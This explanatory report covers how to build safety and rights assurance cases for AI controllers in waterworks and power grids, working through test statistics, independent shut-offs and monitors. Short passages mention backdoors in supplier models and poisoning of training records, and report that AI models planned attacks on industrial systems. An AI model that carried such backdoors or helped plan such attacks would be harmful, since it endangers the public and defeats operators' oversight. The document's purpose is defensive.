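Adelard concludes that an AI component cannot currently be as reliable as conventional software, except in the simplest applications. It accepts that an operator could still justify using AI by showing that a failure would do no harm, that something else would prevent the harm, or that the AI removes a greater risk than it adds.

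### AMLAS as a template

The best-known method for organising evidence about a learned model is the University of York's *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021). It divides the work into six stages, each of which produces evidence and a part of the safety case. The table applies the stages to the chlorine controller.

| Stage | What the waterworks would do |
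|---|---|
| Scoping | Decide which safety requirements the model has to meet, given what the shut-off and the operators can do |
| Safety requirements | Turn these into figures that testers can check, such as the largest acceptable error in a dose |
| Data management | Justify the data as relevant, accurate, balanced and complete |
| Model learning | Train several models, record the design choices and pick the best |
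| Verification | Have a separate team test the model on data that the developers have not used |
| Deployment | Connect the model to the plant, test the whole system, and keep checking the assumptions |

If the verification team finds bad doses in floodwater, the developers return to an earlier stage, perhaps to collect more flood records. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for a car brake that reacts to pedestrians, reports that the full process involves 34 pieces of evidence.

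AMLAS was written mainly for models that learn from past examples with known answers, as K-water's dosing models do. AMLAS covers only the model, and it assumes that the plant's safety requirements are correct. If the engineers never considered the danger of too little chlorine, they could complete all six stages and still miss it.

*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts AMLAS to models that learn by trial and reward, like those researchers have trained to switch power lines. Its example is a simulated delivery vehicle that had to reach its goal in at least 60% of missions, hit an obstacle in no more than 10%, and spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones.

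| | Requirement | 500 random starts | 250 starts near the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missions that reached the goal | At least 60% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Average time in unsafe zones | At most 20 steps | 15.5 steps | 23.5 steps |
| Missions that hit the obstacle | At most 10% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The vehicle met all three requirements when it started from random positions, but failed two of them when it started near the obstacle. A waterworks should likewise deliberately include floods and faulty probes in its controller's tests, because a random sample of days will contain few of either.

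The example also shows how a test can be too lenient. The requirement limits the time in unsafe zones, but Imrie and colleagues compare that limit with the average time across missions, which could meet it even if many missions exceeded it. A waterworks that reported only its average chlorine level would make the same mistake. With 500 trials, the margin of error on 60.8% is also about four percentage points, so the true success rate could be below 60%.

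### Data, simulation and trials

**Data quality.** Good data shows that a model had the chance to learn the right thing, but not that it did. Adelard describes how a model for reading medical scans could learn to recognise the name of the hospital that sent most of the positive cases. A dosing model could learn to raise the dose in November if every flood in its records happened in November. Developers often split one set of records for training and testing, but both parts would have this flaw. Records from a later year would be a better test.

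Floods are rare, so the developers may want to add more flood examples to the training data. This could make the model better in floods but slightly worse on ordinary days, and the safety case should explain the choice.

**Simulation.** A simulator can produce storms that have never hit the plant and faults too dangerous to try on real customers. However, the results are only as good as the simulator. Hawkins and colleagues warn that simulators often neglect sensor noise and that physical wear is very hard to model. If the simulated chlorine probe never gets dirty, the controller will look safer than it is. Simulation is therefore better at finding failures than at showing that there are none.

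In a shadow trial, the controller receives live readings and proposes doses while the existing system runs the water treatment plant. This tests the controller on real water without putting anyone at risk. But its proposals never change the water, so engineers can't see how it would respond to its own mistakes. If it dosed too much, it might correct itself smoothly or swing between too much and too little. To find out, they would have to let it control the pump within narrow limits while an operator watched.

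**Field records.** Records of real operation include these effects. They are strong evidence about common conditions, but weaker evidence about rare ones or about a plant on a different river. They also need to include every occasion on which an operator stepped in. Otherwise, a controller that set ten bad doses could appear to have no failures because staff corrected each dose before it caused an accident.

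### How long would a trial have to run?

Suppose the waterworks adopts the target that European railways use for technical failures that could kill a small number of people, which is one dangerous failure in ten million operating hours. It runs the controller for T hours and sees no dangerous failure. If such failures happen at a constant average rate of λ per hour, the probability of seeing none is e^(−λT). The engineers can reject any rate that would have given a clean trial less than a 5% chance:

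e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λ = 2.996/T, or about 3/T

This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. To bring it down to one failure in ten million hours, T has to be 30 million hours, or about 3,400 years. To meet the aviation target of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, T would have to be about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini examined the problem of validating very high dependability in conventional software in 1993, in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, the main international standard for safety-related electronics, includes a table of how many hours or demands software must complete without failure, and recognises that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way. Engineers can make up for this with conventional software because they understand how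 it works, but they have much less understanding to rely on with a learned model.

An independent shut-off shortens the trial. If the shut-off fails once in 1,000 demands, only one controller failure in 1,000 will reach customers. The controller can then be allowed to fail once in 10,000 hours (about every 14 months), and the trial needs 30,000 hours (about 3.4 years).

| Protection | Failure rate the controller may have | Trial without a dangerous failure |
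|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000,000 hours | 3,400 years |
| Fails once in 100 demands | 1 in 100,000 hours | 34 years |
| Fails once in 1,000 demands | 1 in 10,000 hours | 3.4 years |
| Fails once in 1,000 demands, but 1% of controller failures also disable it | 1 in 110,000 hours | 38 years |

The last row shows that the trial becomes eleven times longer if the controller and the shut-off are not fully independent. It assumes that one controller failure in 100 has a cause that also disables the shut-off, such as a power cut or a shared probe. The engineers have to inspect the wiring, pipework and software for anything the two systems share, because they cannot find such causes by waiting for them.

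The operator also has to prove the figure for the shut-off, which by the same reasoning must work in about 3,000 tests without failing. This is feasible because the engineers can simulate overdoses, and at ten tests a day they would finish in 300 days. The tests should vary as real overdoses would, since repeating one easy test 3,000 times would prove little.

If the shut-off fails during the tests, the engineers may want to repair it and start counting again. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites earlier work showing that it is more cautious to keep the failure in the record and assume the repair changed nothing. Under that rule, one dangerous failure would extend the controller's trial from 3.4 years to 5.4 years.

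If the engineers are 95% confident in each of the two results, the chance that at least one is wrong could still be as high as 10%. To be 95% confident in both, they would need a trial of about 4.2 years and about 3,700 tests.

### When the calculation is too optimistic

The formula counts each hour of the trial as independent evidence, but a controller that has handled one calm July afternoon will probably handle the next, so the second afternoon adds less evidence. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) examines this problem using a nuclear plant's protection system. It finds that assuming independent tests can make the results extremely optimistic, because unreliable software can still be very likely to get through a long test without failing.

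Suppose the river floods four times during the 30,000-hour trial, and the controller makes dangerous errors only in floods. The trial then contains only four relevant tests. A controller that failed in half of all floods would still have about a 6% chance of passing all four.

The waterworks could estimate the controller's failure rate separately for floods, algae and calm water. It would then know that it has strong evidence for calm water and almost none for floods, and its operators could take over when the river rises. *CUBICS* (2026), on estimating the performance of safety-related models, notes that researchers already allow for differences between conditions when they assess autonomous vehicles.

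The formula also assumes that the controller stays the same. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) says tests can support a reliability claim only if they use the same version of the software. A waterworks that retrained its model every spring would never complete a 3.4-year trial. After one year without a failure, it could claim only that the controller fails less than once in about 2,900 hours. To meet the same target, it would need a shut-off that fails less than once in 3,400 demands.

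Engineers can use conservative Bayesian inference to shorten a trial if they already have good reasons to trust the controller. Before the trial, they state how confident they are, for example 80% sure that the failure rate is below some figure. They then calculate the most pessimistic conclusion that fits both this belief and the trial results. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes two extensions of this method. An operator can start with a small deployment and expand it as confidence grows, or carry over some evidence from an earlier version of the controller if there are grounds to believe that the new version is at least as good.

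These methods are useful, but their results depend heavily on the initial belief. For conventional software, engineers can base that belief on a careful development process and on similar systems. A good process is weaker evidence that a learned model is safe, and retraining can make the model worse in unexpected ways. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) adds that researchers designed the published methods for systems that show no failures in testing, whereas AI systems do fail in operation.

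### Using AI safely without making it safe

Winther and Fredriksen (2025) argue in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI* that engineers often try to show that a model is safe when they could instead make the whole system safe without having to trust the model. To show that a model is safe, they may have to choose a simpler one or restrict what it can learn, which removes much of the reason for using AI.

In a modern car, for example, an AI that keeps a comfortable distance from the car in front does not have to be safe if a separate system, using radar and simple rules, prevents collisions. Only that separate system needs rigorous evidence of safety.

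They apply this idea to a plant that already has a conventional controller and an independent safety shut-off. The engineers add the AI and a monitor that watches the process and decides in every control cycle whether the AI or the old controller will run the next one. If the chlorine level starts to rise too far, the monitor gives control back to the old controller, so the shut-off should rarely have to act. The safety case then mainly has to show that the AI and the monitor cannot interfere with the shut-off. Since the safety case doesn't depend on how the AI works inside, the AI could even keep learning while in use.

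Winther and Fredriksen say that safety will then be the same as before. That holds only if the shut-off is not needed more often. Suppose the old controller triggered the shut-off once in ten years and the AI triggers it ten times a year. If the shut-off fails once in every 1,000 times it is triggered, overdosed water will reach customers once in 100 years instead of once in 10,000. The operator should count how often the shut-off is triggered, and stop using the AI if the count gets too high.

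Some plants have no independent safety function, and the old controller keeps the process safe by itself. The operator then has more to prove:

- The monitor will detect trouble and hand over control before the process becomes unsafe.
- The old controller can recover from the situation it takes over.
- Neither the AI nor the monitor can stop the old controller from working.

Whether the old controller can correct an error in time depends on how fast the process changes. A large tank of water gives it some time to correct the dose, while a grid's frequency can fall within seconds.

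Adelard doubts that a conventional fallback will usually be available, because an operator that had one would use it instead of the AI. This objection is good for tasks such as recognising a car on a level crossing, but weaker for waterworks and grids, where older controllers already do the job and operators want AI to do it more cheaply. The fallback has to be safe, but it can be less efficient than the AI. The operator also has to keep it working and make sure that staff still know how to use it.

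### What should the monitor watch?

A monitor can check the conditions, the model itself or the results. To check the conditions, the waterworks would test whether the river water is within the range that the training data covered. Simple limits on each measurement will catch extreme values but not an unfamiliar combination of ordinary ones. Researchers are developing methods to detect such combinations, but Adelard advises against relying heavily on these methods yet.

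Some models also output a confidence score with each answer. Engineers should not treat this score as a probability, because it comes from the same model and may be wrong for the same reasons. For example, a model that misjudges conditions in a river could assign 99% confidence to a dangerous dose.

Watching the results is the most reliable of these options for the waterworks, because a separate probe can measure chlorine whatever the model has done. The operator has to set limits narrow enough for the monitor to act in time, but not so narrow that the old controller runs the plant most of the time and the AI saves little.

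Engineers can sometimes restrict the AI so tightly that every action it can take is safe. For example, they might let it adjust a water treatment dose by no more than 2% either way, after checking that the water stays safe throughout that range. Adelard points out that a random number generator would also be safe under such limits. The operator would still have to show that the AI does the job better than a conventional controller.

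### When stopping causes harm

The protection in these examples usually works by stopping something, as when a reactor shuts down or a railway signal turns red. A grid has no equally safe way to stop. If an AI that balances supply and demand makes a dangerous mistake, automatic relays can save the grid by disconnecting customers, but some of those customers may depend on medical equipment.

The waterworks calculation does not apply to a power grid. The AI at the waterworks was allowed to fail once in 10,000 hours because the protection failed only once in 1,000 demands. On a grid, each AI failure could cause a power cut even when the protection works. In the Harbour and Parkside example, one planned cut a year caused an average of 0.1 deaths. If every AI failure caused a cut as harmful as a planned one, the AI would add almost 0.9 cuts a year and nearly double the deaths.

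The operator therefore has to set two limits, one for failures that the protection misses and another for failures that it catches by causing a cut. If the operator would accept only one extra cut in 20 years, the AI may fail no more than once in about 175,000 hours, and the trial takes about 60 years. Better relays would not shorten the trial, because these cuts happen when the relays work.

A fallback that keeps the grid running can shorten the trial. If the monitor hands control to a conventional system before the relays act, and this works 99 times in 100, the AI can fail as often as once in about 1,750 hours and still meet the limit on power cuts. A trial of about seven months would then be enough to support that limit. The operator would also have to prove that handovers work 99 times in 100, which takes about 300 successful handovers.

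These handovers have to take place in realistic conditions. An AI may save money by running power lines closer to their limits than people would. If it fails while doing so, the old system might have to take over in conditions that its designers never planned for. The operator can avoid this by making the AI keep enough spare capacity for the old system to take over, though this gives up some of the savings.

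The automatic reserve backs up Swissgrid's autopilot, so a moderate mistake would not necessarily disconnect anyone. To use the reserve as evidence of safety, Swissgrid would have to show how large a mistake it can absorb, and that the AI cannot make a larger one or use up the reserve.

The waterworks is between these extremes. Closing the outlet protects customers from an overdose, but they will run out of water if it stays closed. A tank that holds eight hours' supply gives the staff eight hours to fix the problem. Storing water or electricity makes it much easier to argue that using AI is safe.

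### What can engineers prove?

A test covers only the cases engineers try, while a mathematical proof covers every case that fits its assumptions. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore consider a proof that software has no critical defects to be stronger in principle than statistical testing.

Engineers have proved some properties of neural networks. Hawkins and colleagues describe a network that advises drones on how to avoid collisions, for which engineers proved that certain regions contain no inconsistent alerts. Winther and Fredriksen say that such proofs are not practical for very large networks. Even a correct proof may be of little use to an operator. For example, engineers might prove that a camera model's answer stays the same when each pixel in one image changes only slightly, but that doesn't show whether the model can detect a car in the rain.

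A dosing model has only a few inputs, so engineers might be able to prove that its output never exceeds a certain dose. However, a simple limit on the pump would cap the dose just as well, and neither the proof nor the limit would reveal that the probe was reading too low.

Proof is more useful for the conventional software around the model, such as the monitor and the shut-off, because engineers can state exactly what this software must do. For example, they might prove that the shut-off program never crashes, whatever readings it receives.

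Feakins and colleagues doubt that formal proof can work for general-purpose AI models, and they mention long-standing concerns about whether it is practical even for simpler software. A shut-off can run on a very small program, which should be easier to prove correct than most. If a waterworks can get such a proof at a reasonable price, the ALARP test may require it to get one.

Engineers would still have to choose the right property to prove. A proof that the software closes the valve at 6 milligrams of chlorine per litre does not show that the controller is safe if the limit should have been 4.

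### Language-model agents

Agents built on large language models are harder to assess than a dosing model. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers discover what these models can do only after training them, and that testers often have no agreed correct answer to compare with. The supplier may also update the model without the operator's control. Unless the contract guarantees a fixed version, the model could change soon after the operator finishes its safety case.

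Developers of the most capable AI models, known as frontier AI, have begun to plan their own safety cases. Anthropic and Google DeepMind include them in their safety frameworks, and the UK's AI Security Institute made them a research topic in 2024. Feakins and colleagues consider this work valuable but argue that it leaves out much of what makes safety cases effective in other fields. It focuses on tests run shortly before release, and a model tends to be judged safe because those tests found nothing dangerous. Aircraft engineers use tests too, but they also rely on the decisions they made throughout the design to reduce the risk.

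A waterworks or grid operator could not reuse such a case unchanged. One influential proposal defines a catastrophe as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths, so a chlorine overdose that killed 50 people would not count. The developer's evidence could help show that the model will not deliberately deceive its operators, but the developer does not know the plant, so the evidence could not show that the model will operate its valves correctly.

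Measured error rates for language-model agents in grid or plant operation are hard to find. *AI Has to be Reliable Before We Trust it with our Grid* (Knuckey, 2026), a column in an electricity trade publication, quotes a technology executive who says that a popular AI assistant gives him the right source nine times out of ten. That is one person's impression of web searches, and newer models may do better. But an agent that made one decision every five minutes would make 120,000 in 10,000 hours, and only one of them could be dangerous if it were to match the dosing controller in the 3.4-year trial. To show that it met this standard, testers would need to see about 360,000 representative decisions without a dangerous one. They could run that many in a simulator if they had good evidence that it behaved like the real plant.

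Knuckey also describes a more promising demonstration. An operator told an AI connected to a digital copy of a substation to open a disconnector, a switch that isolates equipment. The AI refused because a circuit breaker had to open first. It had derived this rule from the utility's written procedures, without an engineer programming the rule in.

Using the same AI to read the procedures and propose actions is convenient, but it provides weak independent protection because the AI could misunderstand a procedure and then approve its own mistake. An engineer should check the rules and install them in a separate system that the AI can't change.

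Knuckey reports that industry experts want an AI that always gives the same answer to the same question. Consistency makes testing easier, but an AI can give the same wrong answer every time. The experts also want the AI to admit when it does not know and to leave a record that people can trace. These two features would do more than consistency to help operators catch its mistakes.

### Attackers and the independence assumption

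The discussion so far has assumed that failures are accidental, but systems can also be attacked. Bloomfield and Rushby quote a slogan from British government guidance: "if it's not secure it's not safe." An attacker can choose the moment when the river is in flood and the night shift is short-staffed, and can try to disable the controller and the shut-off together. A trial without attacks gives almost no evidence of how often this would succeed.

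If an attack defeated both the controller and the shut-off once in ten years, the rate of dangerous failures would be more than 100 times the target of one in ten million hours, even if both had passed every test.

AI is making such attacks easier to plan. Sabin (2026), in *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems*, reports that the security company Frenos gave ten AI models information about industrial targets and asked them to plan attacks. Three models produced complete plans in about 90% of attempts. The strongest open-weight model, which anyone can download, came from outside the United States and succeeded 36% of the time. Frenos did not name the models, and its industry benefits from concern about attacks. A complete plan doesn't show that an attack would succeed, but a safety case that assumes few people know how to attack a waterworks is now much harder to defend.

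The operator should include a specific security claim in the safety case, such as "nobody can disable both the controller and the shut-off through the plant's network". The best support is a hard-wired shut-off with its own probe and no network connection, since an attacker would have to enter the building to change it. If the shut-off uses the network, the operator needs evidence from people who have tried to break in.

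The model also needs protection before it reaches the plant. Adelard warns that models from outside suppliers may contain backdoors that make them misbehave in particular circumstances. Someone who could alter the plant's past records might also cause the next version to give the wrong dose. The operator should control who can change the training data and check that the model it installs is the one its engineers tested.

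Security evidence also goes out of date even when the system stays the same, because attackers get better tools. A network that resisted every attack last year may be vulnerable now, whereas a shut-off that passed 3,000 tests last year is probably just as reliable today if nobody has changed it.

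## Can one argument cover both safety and rights?

Engineers can put safety and rights into one argument, and doing so can expose conflicts that separate assessments would miss. Researchers at the University of York and the Alan Turing Institute have published templates for this, with examples mostly from healthcare and transport. There is little evidence that the templates work. Some legal scholars also doubt that fundamental rights fit into a method designed to decide how much risk is acceptable.

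### The four layers of the BIG argument

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) proposes a safety case with four layers. BIG stands for "balanced, integrated and grounded", which means that engineers are meant to consider safety alongside matters such as equity and privacy, connect the social questions to the technical ones, and keep the established practices of safety engineering.

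The main claim of the top, ethical layer is that the benefits, the remaining risks and any limits on people's autonomy are distributed equitably among everyone the system affects. The second layer covers the whole system, including its operators and surroundings, and its claim is that the system stays safe both inside and outside the conditions its designers planned for. The third layer covers the model that performs the particular task, and engineers use York's six-stage AMLAS method for this layer. The last layer covers general-purpose models, such as large language models, and engineers need it only if the system uses one.

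For the pump model at the imaginary waterworks, the top layer would cover whether people on the hill put up with low pressure so the company can save electricity. The system layer would cover the pumps, the valves and the operator on shift, and the model layer would cover the training data and tests.

The template covers equity in the most detail. Engineers must show that no group bears risk without any benefit, and that the system does not entrench inequalities. They then record how they settled the remaining trade-offs and why the people affected should accept the result. The template treats an invasion of privacy as a kind of harm, like an injury, rather than giving privacy a separate layer. Leaked meter readings would therefore appear in the same part of the argument as burst pipes.

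Habli and colleagues illustrate the layers with several short examples instead of following one system through every layer. For the ethical layer, they use a robot that helps people dress at home. It has to watch someone who is partly undressed, and it controls the curtains and can contact a support team. Its designers therefore need rules on privacy, dignity and consent as well as injury, and some of those rules may conflict.

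Their best example of connecting the layers is a model that recommends drug doses for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Sudden changes in the dose can harm patients. The original model recommended a sudden change in 35% of cases, compared with 3% for clinicians. Researchers reduced this to 8% by penalising such changes in training. A waterworks could similarly penalise its pump model for leaving any one district at low pressure for long. But the sepsis example concerns physical harm, and Habli and colleagues have no equally complete example for equity. They acknowledge that few practical methods exist for turning ethical principles into requirements, and call for case studies on real systems.

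### Who could reasonably object?

The ethical layer comes from an earlier template called PRAISE. *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the template with an imaginary driverless taxi service. It defines the use of a system as ethically acceptable if the people affected "could not reasonably reject the decision to deploy it". This standard draws on the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. It does not give everyone a veto, because a reasonable objector looks for terms that others could also accept, not just a personal advantage.

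The assessors fill in three tables, which list the benefits, remaining risks and limits on autonomy for each group. Passengers may gain a convenient ride and the operator a profit, while human taxi drivers may lose their jobs. If a group bears only risk, or gets very little benefit and no compensation, the assessors have to change the system or how the operator will use it. The same applies if the system unduly limits anyone's autonomy. If they can't solve the problem, the operator should not deploy the system.

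They also check whether the service would make existing inequalities worse, for instance by making poorer residents travel further for an affordable ride. Engineers and affected people then discuss the remaining trade-offs. They go back and forth between their judgements about the case, ethical principles and practical facts, and adjust the proposal until everyone can accept it. The philosopher John Rawls called this "reflective equilibrium". In the taxi example, people might agree on condition that the council publishes air-quality data and the drivers receive retraining.

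The pump model would be hard to justify under this test. It saves £150,000 a year, so even if the company passed all of that on to its 200,000 customers, each would gain only 75p a year. A dialysis patient on the hill could reasonably reject that trade-off, however large the total saving looks.

The result depends heavily on who takes part. Porter and colleagues warn that the richest and most powerful participants could dominate the discussion, and recommend including the most vulnerable groups and an independent person, such as an ethicist. They also say researchers still lack agreed measures for many entries in the tables, including psychological harm and lost autonomy.

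### A trial on a hospital telephone service

In *Ethics in conversation*, Kaas, Porter and colleagues (2023) tried PRAISE on Dora, a real system that telephones patients of Britain's National Health Service, for example after cataract surgery, and identifies those who need to speak to a clinician. The team, which included staff from Dora's developer, held four workshops.

They found that earlier work had considered the risks to patients more thoroughly than the risks to clinicians. Individual clinicians had little say in whether their hospital used Dora and little control once the calls had started, yet they might take the blame for a mistake. There was a direct trade-off between scale and supervision, because Dora can call 80 patients at once but no clinician can supervise 80 conversations. An operator who watches a whole city's pumps would be in a similar position.

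The workshops also considered patients whom Dora serves badly, such as those who speak little English. These patients might still benefit indirectly, because Dora frees staff time. At one cataract service, this cut the average wait for a follow-up from six weeks to a target of three to four weeks. The team suggested offering patients a human call instead, giving them a number to ring with concerns, and making clear who is responsible for Dora's mistakes.

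These findings are interim, and Kaas and colleagues report suggestions, not changes that a hospital made. They had not yet brought in patient representatives or a wider group of frontline clinicians, whose objections the method is supposed to bring out. They also found no common scale for comparing, for example, a patient's health with a clinician's control over their work. The trial had no comparison group, so a separate rights assessment might have found the same problems.

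### Explaining why the evidence counts

*Ethical Assurance* (Burr and Leslie, 2021) describes a method from the Alan Turing Institute that is more flexible than PRAISE, which fixes the principles in advance. The project team chooses its own goals, preferably together with the people affected. It defines each goal for the particular use, decides what the system and the project must do to meet it, and collects evidence along the way. If the team finds early on that the likely harm outweighs the benefit, it can drop the project. The drawback is that a company could choose goals it already meets.

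The most useful part of the method is the "warrant", the reason a piece of evidence supports a claim. In a hypothetical hospital, a team shows that its triage tool satisfies a mathematical test of fairness. The team must also explain why this is the right test, perhaps because a representative group of stakeholders and experts chose it. At the waterworks, equal readings from street gauges would support a claim of equal service only if street pressure predicts what comes out of people's taps. A caretaker who knows that a tower block's booster pump cuts out could show that street pressure doesn't predict the supply to the flats there.

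The Institute's approach has since become an open-source tool. *Fair by design* (2024) applies it to the claim that a clinical decision support system is fair. *E-LENS* (2025) proposes a similar "ethics assurance case" as a basis for certifying AI.

### A joined argument for a city's water pressure

The waterworks could use these ideas to write a short joined argument for its pump model. The top claim might be: "While the model runs the pumps within the stated limits, the water supply is acceptably safe, every district gets a fair service, and anyone who loses water can get the problem fixed." It depends on three smaller claims. (All figures for this example are illustrative.)

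| Claim | Evidence | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| **Contamination and burst pipes.** Pressure stays high enough to keep dirty water out of the pipes and does not surge enough to burst them. | Simulated pump failures, live tests of independent relief valves, water samples, and burst records from before and during a trial | Gauges that report every few minutes can miss a surge that lasts a second. |
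| **Equal service.** No district spends more than ten minutes a week below the minimum pressure, and every home with a dialysis machine has a backup supply. | Pressure records for each district, readings from upper floors, inspections of the backups, and notes of meetings with residents | Some patients may be missing from the company's register. |
| **Complaint and remedy.** Anyone who loses water can reach a person who can raise the pressure within an hour, and can later get an explanation and compensation. | Staged complaints, including some at night and in other languages, stored records of the model's settings, and records of repairs and payments | People who don't know whom to call leave no complaint. |

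The claim about contamination is needed because dirty water from the surrounding soil can enter pipes through cracks if the water pressure falls too far. Low pressure on the hill is therefore a safety problem as well as a question of equal service.

The equal-service claim sets a limit for each district because a city-wide average could look excellent even if one district had poor service. If customers on the hill had 40 minutes of low pressure a week and customers everywhere else had two, the average would be only 3.3 minutes.

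Even a limit for each district would not protect the six dialysis patients. Suppose the company cuts the hill's low pressure to a single five-minute dip each week, at a random time. If each patient has three four-hour treatments a week, a dip has about a 7% chance of interrupting any one patient's treatment. That would be about 23 interrupted treatments a year among the six patients. The district would easily meet its limit despite these interruptions, so the claim also has to require a backup supply for each patient.

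For the complaint claim, the company should compare complaints with the pressure records. If the hill has the lowest pressure but the fewest complaints, residents there may not know they can complain. The company also can't count its compensation scheme as a complete remedy, because a customer may still need to go to a regulator or a court.

Joining the claims makes conflicts between them easier to see. Suppose the company can keep the hill at its present pressure only by raising the pressure in the valley's old pipes, which would then burst more often and flood four more homes a year. Safety engineers working alone might set a maximum pressure for the valley that makes the rights assessors' minimum for the hill impossible to meet. In a joined argument, both limits support the same top claim, so a reviewer can see that the pumps cannot meet them both.

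The company could then look for another solution, such as a separate booster pump at the foot of the hill. If the pump cost £50,000 a year, the company would still keep £100,000 of its saving, without endangering the dialysis patients or flooding more homes in the valley.

### Do rights belong in a safety argument?

A post on the University of Oxford law faculty's blog (2025) points out that the EU AI Act lets providers judge what "residual risk" is acceptable. This is the language of product safety rather than of a bill of rights. The same criticism applies to PRAISE, whose central claim about justice refers to "tolerable residual risk". A resident may wonder who decided that a risk to their rights was tolerable, though an engineer may find the phrase natural.

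In *The EU AI Act*, Almada and Petit (2025) warn that combining product safety law with fundamental rights law can fail if legislators ignore the structural differences between them. In another version of the article, they compare the Act to a medley that risks providing too little of both. The European Commission's draft guidelines already partly separate the two, since a component designed only to prevent harm to rights does not count as a safety component.

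Marusvić, in *The Role of Article 114 TFEU in Balancing Fundamental Rights*, is more optimistic. Article 114 is the treaty provision that the EU uses to pass laws for its single market, and is a legal basis of the AI Act. Marusvić argues that its role has grown from helping the market work to building a regulated market that also protects public interests, especially fundamental rights. If so, the EU can use market law to protect rights, but this doesn't ensure that a supplier's engineers will examine those rights properly.

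One difference between safety and rights is that a company can violate a right without causing measurable harm. Malgieri and Santos (2025), in *Assessing the (severity of) impacts on fundamental rights*, attribute this point to the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt and note that the EU's Court of Justice also looks for violations instead of harm. If a water company secretly used meter readings to work out when people were at home, it could violate their privacy even if nobody used the information to burgle a house. Engineers who listed only hazards that could injure someone would miss this violation.

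Malgieri and Santos think that assessors who count only harm will favour what is easiest to measure, namely money and health. They also criticise the purely legal approach because, if a right is either violated or not, assessors have no way to judge the severity of an effect, although several EU laws require them to.

Their solution is to measure the degree of interference with a right. Staring at a stranger in a crowd interferes slightly with the stranger's private life. Filming the stranger is worse, filming through a living-room window is worse still, and filming someone in the toilet is among the most serious cases. The Court of Justice also measures how serious an interference is when it decides whether a public interest can justify it.

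Malgieri and Santos reject words such as "gravity" and "magnitude" as synonyms for severity. They propose assessing interference from several perspectives, including how individuals, groups and society experience it. For the pump model, an assessor could then record that repeated low pressure on the hill makes older residents there feel neglected, even if no single drop does much harm.

MediaLaws' *Assessing the Impact of Artificial Intelligence Systems on Fundamental Rights* describes a method called FRIAct that combines severity and probability into a score for each right in the EU Charter. These scores could help the waterworks compare two versions of its model or decide what to investigate first. Adding them together would be misleading, because better privacy could then offset a greater danger to dialysis patients.

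A joined argument puts rights next to savings, which could encourage a company to trade one for the other. Its defenders can reply that the proportionality test already allows some interference with many rights, but that test is stricter than a cost-benefit comparison. If a booster pump would protect water pressure on the hill and preserve most of the £150,000 saving, the company cannot use the full saving to justify low pressure there. PRAISE has a similar safeguard, since assessors must remove unacceptable arrangements before they discuss trade-offs.

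A pressure record can show that the hill had low pressure for 40 minutes, but not that this was unlawful discrimination. That depends on the company's reasons, the alternatives and the law, and a court may disagree with the company's lawyers. The argument should keep measurements separate from legal opinions, and each opinion should include its reasons and the name of the lawyer responsible. Burr and Leslie borrow from legal rules of evidence and treat every such argument as open to challenge.

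Malgieri and Santos discuss a proposal by the legal scholars Karen Yeung and Lee Bygrave that assessors treat uncertainty about whether something violates a right as a risk in itself. A practice that closely resembles a clear violation would then call for more caution. Malgieri and Santos object that people may disagree about which violations are clear. Still, when it is unclear whether a practice violates a right, the waterworks could list that as an unresolved doubt, which is more honest than marking the claim as proven.

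A claim about equal service might be overlooked if it occupies one box in a long safety case that only engineers read. The Nimrod aircraft's safety case shows that a team can leave even deadly hazards unresolved in such a file. A short summary for residents would help, as would giving someone outside the engineering team responsibility for the rights claims.

A claim's position in the argument also matters. If the waterworks put its equal-service claim beneath the claim that the system is acceptably safe, a reviewer could dismiss low pressure on the hill as a minor defect in a safe system. BIG avoids this by putting ethics at the top. In the water example, the three claims have equal standing, so the top claim fails if any of them fails.

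Keeping safety and rights entirely apart would not work either, because the European right-to-life cases have already turned some safety duties into rights duties. Separate safety and rights teams would both have to examine the danger to the dialysis patients.

### Three ways to combine them

The waterworks could write one merged argument, keep two documents that refer to each other, or turn the main findings of a rights assessment into fixed constraints within the safety case.

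| Design | What it protects | What it costs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One merged argument | People who would suffer from conflicts between safety and rights measures | Engineers, lawyers and residents have to work on the same argument and review it again after important changes. | The company may trade rights away or bury them in technical detail. |
| Two documents with cross-references | The independence of the rights assessors, who can reject the system even if the engineers approve it | The teams repeat some work, and someone has to keep the references up to date. | The documents may stop matching after the company changes the model. |
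| A safety case with fixed rights constraints | Minimum standards that the model and its operators may not give up to save money | The company has to assess rights first to choose the constraints, and may lose some of its savings. | The constraints cover only the problems that the assessors foresaw. |

A merged argument would be most useful while the waterworks is still designing the system, because the waterworks could add the booster pump before signing a contract. The argument would be harder to maintain later, because each time the company retrained the model, engineers, lawyers and residents might all have to check their parts again, even if the change affected only one part.

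With two documents, the cross-references have to be specific. A note in the safety case to "see the rights assessment" would not prevent the conflict over pressure. The company could instead keep a shared list of the settings both documents rely on, such as the minimum pressure on the hill and the maximum in the valley. Nobody could change a setting until both teams had checked the effect.

Fixed constraints are the easiest to enforce during operation. A separate monitor could hand control back to the old pump controller whenever the model was about to let water pressure on the hill fall below the minimum. Other constraints could forbid the model from reading individual meters or require the company to keep its complaints line open all night.

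A constraint can be wrong in an emergency. During a large fire, firefighters might need so much water that the pressure on the hill has to fall. The company should decide beforehand who may suspend the constraint, for how long, and how it will warn the dialysis patients. A limit can also become a target. If the hill had nine minutes of low pressure every week and the valley had two, the company would stay within its ten-minute limit while consistently treating the hill worse than the valley, so it should also track the gap between districts.

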